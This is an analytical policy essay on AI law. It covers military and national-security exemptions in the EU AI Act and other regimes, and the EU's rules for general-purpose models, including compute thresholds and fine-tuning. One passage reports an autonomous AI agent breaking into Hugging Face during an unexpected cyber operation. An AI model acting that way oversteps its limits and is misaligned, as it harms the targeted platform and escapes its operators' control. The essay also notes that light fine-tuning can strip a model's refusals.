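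| Instrument | How it draws the line | Who or what falls outside | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, defence | "Matters relating to national defence" are out of scope | All defence activities | Other international law and national rules |
| Framework Convention, national security | A state "shall not be required to apply" it | Public bodies and contractors, if the state chooses | Human rights law and respect for democratic processes |
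| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "solely for national defense or security purposes", within a decree | AI for the listed tasks | Other Korean law and the agencies' own rules |
| United States, M-25-21 | AI as a "component of a National Security System" | Agencies' intelligence, command, weapon and classified systems | NSPM-11 and policies issued under it |
| Brazil, Senate bill | Developed and used solely for national defence | Purpose-built defence systems | Existing Brazilian law |
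| Japan, AI promotion law | No military exemption | No one, but the law has no penalties | Non-binding guidelines |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Not applicable | Data protection law, with its own exemptions |
| China, generative AI measures | Covers services offered to the public | All non-public use, civilian or military | Data law and military rules |

### Measuring the gap across countries

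The widest recent comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), leaves out military AI. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, and defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced models but still matters as a market or rule-maker. The sample includes Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

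Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites for rules on general-purpose AI. They recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When they found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" only if they had finished the search and an outside expert had reviewed the results for that jurisdiction. If they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain.

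Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security instruments from their mapping for two reasons. First, AI laws frequently exempt these fields, and they name the EU's clause as the clearest example of exemptions that "recur across the sample". Second, the rules that govern the exempt fields are often unpublished, so a researcher who finds nothing cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist, and any count would be "systematically incomplete". The mapping therefore supports the claim that military exemptions are common, but it does not count them or compare their breadth.

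The number of military exemptions in published laws would be a poor measure of how much protection is missing. Japan's AI promotion law has none and the AI Act has one, although the EU gives its residents far more binding protection against civilian AI. An exemption from a voluntary guideline, however broadly worded, removes no legal duty, and Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

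Comparing duties would be more informative. For a given system, such as facial recognition software, a researcher could list the binding duties that apply when the police use it and check which remain when an army does. In the EU, many would disappear once the postponed rules take effect. Fewer would disappear in South Korea, and in Japan the AI law would make almost no difference. This method would not count any duties that military rules impose in their place.

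Researchers can count how many of those rules are published, even if they cannot find out how many exist. A secret rule may restrain the officials who know of it, but people harmed by an AI system cannot rely on it in a complaint, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows it. A count of published military rules would show how much the public can hold its government to. In the United States, for example, EPIC could identify which safeguards the 2026 memorandum left out because the 2024 framework was public. If the framework had been classified, its withdrawal might have gone unnoticed.

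## Reasons for exempting military AI, and the replies

The EU gives its official reasons for the military exemption in two sentences of Recital 24, one about defence and the other about national security. Fuller arguments appear in leaked minutes of the negotiations, a paper by defence officials and arms companies, and academic work. Civil society groups and legal scholars usually accept part of each argument but deny that it justifies such a wide exemption.

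### Legal authority

The EU has only the powers, or "competences", that its treaties give it, and those treaties leave national security to the member states. EU rules on how an army or intelligence service uses AI could therefore be invalid, even if they were sensible. Also, if the civilian authorities that enforce the AI Act halted a system during an operation, they would be making a security decision.

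*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) cites minutes of a meeting of EU ambassadors on 18 November 2022, at which France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, suspect that the European Commission wanted to avoid legal challenges over the EU's powers.

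The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law replied during the drafting that the Act sets minimum standards for products on the EU market and leaves security policy to governments. It also said that the EU shares power with its member states over "freedom, security and justice", which includes policing and borders. *The AI Act isn't enough*, by the digital rights network EDRi, adds that the EU treaties do not require lawmakers to exclude national security completely.

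The Center's distinction between products and policy works well for a provider's duties, such as testing and documentation, because a company completes most of them before an agency uses the system. It works less well for a deployer's duties because they affect how the agency operates. Competence is therefore a good reason to exempt an intelligence service's use of a system, but a weaker one for exempting the company that sells it.

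The argument also concerns only who should regulate military AI, since each member state could pass its own rules. In *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, a post for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Fanucci and Connolly accept that states have this power. They expect separate national rules to be ineffective because defence policies are interconnected and affect people in other countries.

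The EU funds military AI despite its limited competence in defence. Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the European Defence Fund finances FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on cyber incidents in military networks. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify attributes this to constitutional limits and national sovereignty. But a funder can attach conditions to its grants without claiming authority over an army, and the Fund already refuses to finance lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

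### Secrecy

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by experts from defence ministries, industry and research institutes, says that regulators must balance transparency against the military's "requirement for secrecy, autonomy, and rapid decision-making". If the Act's duty to declare a system's accuracy applied to software that recognises vehicles from the air, an enemy could use detailed figures for each type of weather and terrain to decide when to move and where to hide. Even an entry in a public register could reveal that an intelligence service has a capability its targets don't know about.

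However, most of the duties do not require publication, so an army can test a system, keep logs and train operators to override it without telling outsiders. The Act already limits disclosure for the police, migration and border authorities, whose high-risk systems go into a non-public section of the EU's register. If one of these authorities develops its own high-risk system, Article 78 lets it keep the technical documentation on its premises, where only inspectors with security clearance may see it. Legislators could have extended this arrangement to intelligence services and armies. The arrangement is untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

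Independent inspectors already oversee secret military work in other fields. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a civilian body, licenses and inspects the sites where the country makes its nuclear warheads, but does not regulate the warheads' design. The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to review safety at nuclear weapons plants. The board cannot give orders, but it sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

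Oversight of intelligence services can include their operations. In the Netherlands, an independent board must approve certain intrusive methods before the services use them, and a review committee with access to secret files examines their work afterwards. Constantino and van der Linden cite this committee's report on automated tools for searching open sources. The committee published a summary of the report. It could therefore examine secret uses of software and still tell the public something about them.

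Military AI would be harder to inspect than a nuclear site. The European Defence Agency expects that armed forces may need to update a model overnight for a mission the next day. Inspectors could hardly approve every version, but they could audit the army's procedure for approving them. Inspectors would need both security clearance and expertise in machine learning, and armies and AI companies want to hire the same people.

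Secrecy also makes oversight more necessary. In *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes how national security agencies secretly use AI systems that are themselves hard to understand. A Just Security article, also titled *The Double Black Box*, warns that secrecy can encourage "sloppiness, group think, and other confounding habits" even among capable officials with good intentions. Lawfare's review of the book mentions two cases in which public pushback led agencies to change their plans. Inspectors with security clearance cannot fully replace such pressure, because the public cannot object to programmes it does not know about.

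Governments have also claimed secrecy for systems with little connection to defence. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, the software that Spain uses to decide who gets help with electricity bills. The government cited national security when it refused to release the source code to the campaign group Civio in 2018. Spain's Supreme Court rejected this justification in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. Serbia's government also cited national security to deny an equality commissioner access to an algorithm for social benefits. Neither dispute arose under the AI Act, but both are reasons to let an independent body test a claim of secrecy before the claim exempts a system from any duties.

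### Competition with rivals

An army that must document and retest its software could fall behind one that faces no such rules. Soldiers could die because of the delay, and a visible weakness could encourage an attack. The publisher's description of Deeks's book says China has "fewer legal and values-based constraints on its pursuit of military AI". Constantino and van der Linden acknowledge a humanitarian form of the argument, that it may be irresponsible not to use AI if it improves military decisions.

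The strongest support for this argument is that military systems may need updates overnight. Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after substantially modifying a high-risk system, with some exceptions for changes it planned in advance. A civilian recruitment tool can wait for a new assessment, but an air defence system may not be able to if the enemy has just changed tactics.

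The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law answers that the Act's requirements are "very basic" and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified. Armies need these qualities even more than civilian users do, because enemies deliberately try to deceive their systems. The European Defence Agency itself recommends that armed forces test and validate updated models in controlled settings before gradually introducing them into live missions. The two sides therefore largely agree on the need for testing. Competition is a good reason for a faster procedure and perhaps for suspending some duties in wartime, but it hardly justifies having no required procedure in peacetime, when armies buy and test most of their equipment.

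The critics' argument is harder to make for the Act's bans. Fanucci and Connolly mention that Ukraine's defence ministry used Clearview AI, a face recognition service, to identify Russians. Clearview built its database from photographs collected across the internet, a practice the Act bans. A country at war that followed the ban would have lost a tool it considered useful. A narrow wartime exception could cover this use without letting intelligence services collect their own residents' faces in peacetime.

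Unregulated competition has drawbacks too. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that governments may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services as civilian advances become militarily important. Fanucci and Connolly accept that European defence policy must take account of the United States, China and Russia, and call for common minimum safeguards in Europe. Common rules would stop European states from undercutting one another, but they would not bind Russia or China, so any loss of speed would affect only European armies.

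### Product-safety law and weapons

Product-safety law assumes that a good product does not injure people. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but a missile guidance program that works correctly helps kill people. A civilian regulator would have to decide which deaths were acceptable, and product-safety law has no method for doing so. Recital 24 of the Act leaves the question to international law.

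The European Defence Agency adds some technical mismatches:

- Civil aircraft fly in conditions that regulators define in advance, while enemies deliberately change the conditions in which military systems work.
- Military training data are often scarce and secret, and can become obsolete when a mission moves to a new environment. A provider may therefore be unable to show that its data are representative, as the Act requires.
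- Most standards for trustworthy AI cover only systems that learn from labelled examples, but armed forces also want systems that learn by trial and error or combine several methods.

But the exemption also covers military uses other than weapons. Fanucci and Connolly's examples include software that sorts job applications, trains personnel, maps territory or helps drivers navigate. Product-safety law fits these uses well. A recruitment assistant that ranks women below equally qualified men is as faulty in an army as in a hospital, and Fanucci and Connolly cite an Amazon tool that favoured male candidates. The AI Act treats the hospital's assistant as high-risk, but an army that uses one to select soldiers is probably exempt.

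Even for weapons, those who have studied how well AI regulation fits military use tend to want different rules rather than none. The Agency recommends a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI for defence, with strict risk management and data governance that "may be inspired from those mandated by the EU AI Act". *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) considers the EU unlikely to add military AI to the Act but suggests using the Act's risk framework as a guide for a separate European agreement. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls for new rules specifically for AI-powered weapons, which it defines as those in which AI takes part in targeting, advising or decision-making.

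The AI Act already uses separate rules for some civilian products. Few of its provisions apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it updates those laws. Constantino and van der Linden regard this as a different way of imposing the requirements, not a true exemption. By contrast, the Act exempts armed forces without requiring anyone to write military versions of its rules.

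### Existing military discipline

Armed forces set technical requirements in their contracts, test equipment before accepting it and certify aircraft before they fly. Commanders can also be responsible for what their troops do. Besliu quotes Gambula's view that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. An arms company that fails an acceptance test can lose the sale, which may worry it more than a fine. Adding civilian checks to the military ones could create more paperwork without making the systems safer.

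Intelligence services can have comparable rules. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the country's services to ensure the quality of their data and use trustworthy algorithmic models. They compare these duties to the AI Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy, and accept that the Netherlands may not need further regulation. But they ask what happens in states whose intelligence services have a questionable record. The AI Act exempts those services on the same terms, whether or not national law has similar safeguards.

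Military procurement of AI also has gaps. In 2025 the European Defence Agency was still proposing how ministries should buy AI systems. Its draft process includes a technical risk assessment before the critical design review, so that military staff can judge the dangers while engineers can still change the design. The agency also says defence needs standards for training with little data and for approving frequent updates. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Besliu that military systems change so often that they would need continuous monitoring.

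Procurement mainly protects the buyer. An army wants drone software that finds its targets and doesn't crash, and a supplier who delivers that has fulfilled the contract. The people a system wrongly identifies are not parties to that contract. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an intelligence tool that flags the wrong person while searching public sources. Officials obtain a warrant, put the person under surveillance and build a profile, and in the worst case a prosecution follows. The intelligence service may still be satisfied with the tool if it also finds real suspects.

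Other laws may help that person. Maggiore and colleagues quote the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker, who expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replies that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected often find it hard to complain. This objection is especially serious for secret systems, because people can't complain about being flagged by software if they don't know it happened. Existing discipline is therefore a better argument for exempting aircraft and missiles, which armies test extensively, than for exempting surveillance software.

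### A conditional exemption

Most critics object to a blanket exemption, which removes every duty, including those that would not interfere with defence or security. They do not ask legislators to regulate weapons in the same way as recruitment tools. While the Act was a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by seven other groups including EDRi and Access Now, proposed instead that national security exemptions always be subject to tests of strict necessity and proportionality. An exemption would be necessary only if the agency could not do its work without it, and proportionate only if the benefit justified the harm to people's rights.

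The Center's draft wording was less exact. It said only that a national security exemption would be "without prejudice" to other EU law, so a court would have had to derive both tests from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Center also limited the military exemption to operations under the EU's common foreign policy. Read literally, this would have applied the Act to much of what national armies do on their own. Governments were never likely to accept that, and the fit argument is a reason to think they were right to refuse, at least for weapons.

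Prabu and Wisniak, who work at the Center, have since set out more precise conditions based on EU case law. To use the exemption, a government would need a judge's prior authorisation and would have to show a genuine threat that was present or at least foreseeable. The exemption would also be limited in time. Fanucci and Connolly would add risk and impact assessments before and during use. Constantino and van der Linden want harmonised rules on necessity, proportionality and continuous oversight for intelligence work.

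Suppose an intelligence service wanted to use face recognition at an airport to find terrorism suspects. Under these proposals, it would have to explain to a judge or another independent body which of the Act's duties would obstruct the search. The body could lift the duty to register the system publicly, because registration would reveal the operation, but the service would still have to test the software's error rate and keep a log, since neither would reveal anything to the suspects. The exemption would expire after a fixed period unless the service showed that the threat continued.

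Case-by-case approval would be slow and would leave companies unsure of their duties, which they must know before they sell a product. Legislators could reduce both problems by keeping the provider's basic duties in all cases and making only the deployer's duties conditional. An army could also obtain approval for a class of systems instead of each one. But a body that approved every request would recreate the blanket exemption, so the proposal depends on the body being independent and having access to secret information.

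### Weapons, surveillance and border control

Some of the five arguments support broader exemptions than others. The table shows how far each applies to weapons, to surveillance by intelligence services and to border control, which the AI Act currently covers.

| Argument | Weapons | Intelligence surveillance | Border control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong | Strong for the agency's use, weaker for the company's sale | Weak, because the EU shares power over borders |
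| Secrecy | Supports limits on publication | Supports limits on publication | The Act already limits publication |
| Competition | Supports faster procedures | Applies to foreign threats, hardly to watching residents | Weak |
| Fit | Strong | Weak, because errors harm people as they do in police work | Weak |
| Existing discipline | Fairly strong for systems that armies certify | Depends on national law | Weak, because military procurement and command rules do not apply |

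Only legal competence and secrecy are strong arguments for exempting both weapons and surveillance. Secrecy does not require an exemption if inspectors with security clearance are available. The main argument for exempting intelligence services is therefore competence, which depends on what a government may call national security. An early draft of the Council of Europe's treaty exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits the word "essential".

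Governments have described the threat broadly. France has analysed communications metadata with algorithms since 2015 to find possible terrorists, and a 2024 law allows it to experiment with a similar method against foreign interference. Prabu and Wisniak quote the French parliament's intelligence committee, which called that interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". An exemption justified by a threat with no foreseeable end could be permanent.

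Governments have also made a commercial version of the competition argument. Maggiore and colleagues report that in November 2023 France warned of companies moving to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of surveillance technologies. That warning does not concern an enemy's military strength, and companies in almost any regulated industry could threaten to move. France had already authorised AI-powered cameras for the 2024 Paris Olympics, which Amnesty International called "a serious threat to civic freedoms and democratic principles". Officials defended the cameras as a public security measure, but the exemption does not cover public security.

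Governments sought separate exceptions for border control. Greece's ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" from any ban for prisons and border zones, according to the minutes. The final Act covers border authorities but gives them lighter duties than most other users of high-risk AI. In Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, Caterina Rodelli of Access Now calls this a "separate parallel framework" for police and migration authorities. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes a total exemption until at least 2031 for high-risk systems that EU and national authorities use. However, the Act limits this delay to systems already on the market or in use by a set date.

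Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to extend the national security exemption to border management. Of the five arguments, only secrecy gives this extension much support, and the Act already addresses secrecy through a non-public register and security-cleared inspectors. A border agency that checks asylum seekers or airline passengers is doing civilian work under laws that the EU helped to write. Its software can wrongly flag a traveller, who may have more to lose than a job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool.

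## How the EU came to regulate large language models

In the same negotiations that produced the military exemption, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep large language models out of the AI Act's binding rules. They largely failed, and the Act now has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### A law built around intended uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the purpose their providers declared. This approach works for a program that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants. An LLM has no such purpose when its developer finishes training it, and the proposal regulated finished systems, not the models inside them. If a developer sold access to a model without naming a high-risk use, it would have had almost no duties, and a software company that turned the model into a recruitment assistant would have had to meet all the duties of a high-risk provider.

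OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its negotiating position. Users could ask it to draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or rank CVs. None of these was its declared purpose, so under the 2021 text OpenAI's main duty would probably have been to tell users they were dealing with a machine.

Lawmakers then had to decide whether to regulate only the products people use or the whole production chain. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) compares foundation models to wholesale components in telecoms, which other companies buy and build into their services. The Council preferred to start with light rules and tighten them after further analysis by the Commission, while Parliament wanted strict rules from the start.

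By autumn 2023 Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had moved towards two tiers of rules. "High-impact" models would have faced extra duties, including red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave) before release and outside audits afterwards. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected this approach, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

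### "Mandatory self-regulation"

Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces the text. The three governments wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI systems (finished products) and to leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They also rejected dividing models into two tiers.

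The only element the paper called mandatory was a model card, which every developer would have had to write and make available. The card would explain how the model worked and what its limits were. The governments suggested including, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A code of conduct might have asked for more, but a developer that found a serious bias could have met the mandatory requirement by reporting it on the card, without fixing it.

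Enforcement would have been weak. A governance body could have checked the cards, companies could have reported developers that broke the code, and the authority would have published suspected breaches, but no sanctions would have applied at first. The EU could have introduced sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules and failed to correct reported breaches. It would also have had to analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment first. Since fines would presumably have needed a new law, developers could have expected years without any risk of a penalty.

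Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply from a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes the plan as "exempting foundation models from regulation entirely". That slightly overstates the exemption, because developers would still have had to publish the cards. But the plan would have exempted foundation models, as a technology, from every duty except disclosure, and for some years developers would have faced no penalty for failing to disclose.

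The exemption would have helped two young European developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Verfassungsblog's article says the governments acted under pressure from these companies. The Future of Life Institute writes only that the aim was "presumably" to protect them. The joint paper names neither company but says the rules should let "European players" emerge and compete in the global AI race.

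The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, made the commercial argument more openly. It feared that high compliance costs and the forced disclosure of trade secrets would put models "made in Europe" at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable objection to heavy duties on every developer, since start-ups have fewer lawyers than large companies such as Google. It seems a weaker objection to a two-tier system, which would have placed the heaviest duties on the most capable models, though the companies may have expected to build such models themselves.

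Parliament reacted angrily. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quoted a Parliament official who called the paper "a declaration of war". The whole Act was at risk, with the final round of talks due on 6 December.

### Regulating the use or the technology

The three governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". This argument has considerable merit. The same model can suggest recipes and rank asylum claims, and its developer cannot foresee every use thousands of customers will find for it. A hospital knows far more than the developer about what could go wrong there. Rules tied to applications also last longer, because a practice such as hiring changes more slowly than machine learning.

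Supporters compared a model to a hammer, arguing that no manufacturer can design a hammer that can't be used to hit someone. The Future of Life Institute answers that few other products can give people instructions for writing malware or spreading a pathogen. It also notes that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models directly, so a model is a product in its own right.

Some of the strongest objections to self-regulation came from small companies that build on other firms' models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized businesses, said it would shift responsibility for compliance onto these businesses. According to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), the Alliance wanted outside assessors to check large foundation models, so that compliance would begin "at the source".

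The company that makes the recruitment assistant, for example, can test whether it ranks women below equally qualified men, rewrite its instructions and add a filter. But the company cannot remove the cause if the bias comes from text the developer used in training, and the next version of the model may bring the bias back in another form. A bank might get the developer's help by making it a condition of a large contract, but a firm with ten employees has no such leverage. If the same flaw affects a thousand products, the maker of each one must find it and work around it, although the developer could fix it once for all of them.

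The German AI Association accepted part of this argument even though it supported the three governments. It wanted the Act to focus on high-risk applications and opposed tiers based on computing power, but it also called for a clear list of minimum duties for model developers. It warned that without enough documentation, downstream companies would face a liability risk they "cannot adequately manage". Both sides therefore agreed that downstream companies needed information from model developers. They disagreed about whether the law should require developers to provide it, and whether anyone should check what they wrote.

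The objection from small companies supports a duty to document a model and, to some extent, test it. It does not by itself justify heavy safety rules for every model, because many flaws matter only in certain uses, and the company that chooses the use is often best able to find them.

Other harms can occur before any customer has chosen a use. A thief could steal a model from the developer's servers. An agent could do damage while the developer is testing it or using it internally, when a rule on applications would have no customer to cover. This concern was fairly abstract in 2023 but has become more concrete since OpenAI began to report misbehaviour by its agents.

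In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-in as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident.

A rule based on intended purpose is hard to apply here because nobody had declared the break-in as a purpose. A supporter of application rules could reply that running an agent is itself a use and that hacking is already a crime, but criminal law generally requires intent and applies only after the damage is done. Duties to test a model's capabilities and secure it could prevent some incidents, and only the developer can carry them out at that stage. One break-in is weak evidence of how often agents behave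 this way, but it shows why a duty to report incidents is useful, since outsiders otherwise depend on what the company chooses to publish.

The governments' claim therefore holds for harms that depend on the task, such as unfair hiring, as long as the company responsible for the task has enough information about the model. But some harms come from the model's own capabilities and can occur whoever uses it, or even when nobody is directing it, and the claim doesn't hold for these. This is a reason to require documentation from most developers and safety testing from those with the most capable models, which is roughly what the final Act does.

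### What the Act requires of developers

Negotiators agreed on two tiers in the trilogue that began on 6 December 2023. Some governments were still unhappy and discussed reopening the talks, since four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council. Genna recounts that the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers sets out the duties, which depend on whether a model is open source and whether it poses systemic risk:

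| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
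| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | No | No | Yes |

The documentation for the authorities covers the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The developer gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. Downstream companies get separate documentation without having to ask, describing the model's intended tasks, how to integrate it, and the type and source of the data the developer used. The maker of the recruitment assistant still cannot inspect the training text, but the developer must now give it a description of that text.

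The duties for ordinary models are light. Genna considers them reasonable and no significant obstacle to developing a model. For models with systemic risk, Genna thinks the burden will depend on how the Commission applies the rules, for instance on how much adversarial testing it requires.

Open-source developers get relief on the theory that openness already provides much of the transparency the Act seeks. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, the developer must not charge for it, and the parameters, architecture and information on use must be public. Developers of models with systemic risk get no relief, because publishing a model's parameters does not make it safer and makes it impossible to recall. The theory also has a weakness for smaller models, because a small company that downloads an open model's parameters cannot learn from them which data shaped the model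 or where it tends to fail.

The Act only partly covers harm from models before their release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can be well before training ends. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Although some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a company that trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own research could still argue that most of the duties do not apply yet.

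### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

A model poses systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) stands in for this because capabilities are hard to measure. Developers can estimate the training compute of an LLM with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

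Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs:

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

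This is below the threshold, so the developer has only the ordinary duties. For a model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same text, the result is about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold, so its developer has the extra duties as well. The smaller model would also pass the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

A lower figure helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. This is the typical compute, according to the guidelines, for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data, which by the formula means about 17 trillion tokens. When The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose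 AI model or not?* reported on the guidelines, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 possible cases.

The lower figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the figure can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

Compute is a practical measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. Developers can also calculate it before training, since they have to plan and pay for the computers. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more relevant, but the model has to exist first, and testers can miss abilities that users later discover. These advantages help explain why other laws also use compute, including California's, which sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

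The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Several things can make a model more capable without adding much to the total:

- Better training methods and cleaner data produce more ability from the same number of operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for training strong models cheaply, changes the relevance of the measure.
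- Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time would need 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, well under the threshold.
- Users can let a finished model reason for longer or connect it to a web browser and other tools. Neither changes the compute that went into training.

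The Act has two ways to correct for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reprints, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data as well as compute. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to convince the Commission that the model is not among the most capable, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

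The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Genna worries that the Commission could in effect "conduct a real industrial policy" by choosing which models to designate.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task. Few small companies could afford to do this if every fine-tuner had all the duties of the original developer. But if fine-tuners had no duties, a company could turn a modest model into a far more capable one without being responsible for the result.

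Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. This threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer always counts as part of the same model, so the developer cannot escape its duties by releasing an updated version.

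For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A company retraining all the model's parameters would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach that limit. A software company might fine-tune its recruitment assistant on a billion tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the limit. The rule therefore leaves out nearly all fine-tuning, including most of the work a defence contractor would do to adapt a civilian model. Companies that fine-tune a model still have any duties that come with providing an AI system.

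Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a fallback for companies that do not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. They use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as the limit if the model poses systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of the limit for a company that knows the true figure. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a much stricter limit.

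The rule's more serious weakness is that it measures the effort put into changing a model rather than the resulting danger. The Commission wants to catch changes that significantly affect a model's abilities or its systemic risk, but a small amount of fine-tuning, far below the limit, can weaken a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. A rule based on effect would catch such cases, but it would require each fine-tuner to test for the effect, which is the burden the Commission wanted to avoid.

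### The Code of Practice

The Act states the developers' duties in general terms. For example, it requires an adequate level of cybersecurity without defining that level. The details are in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for developers of systemic-risk models.

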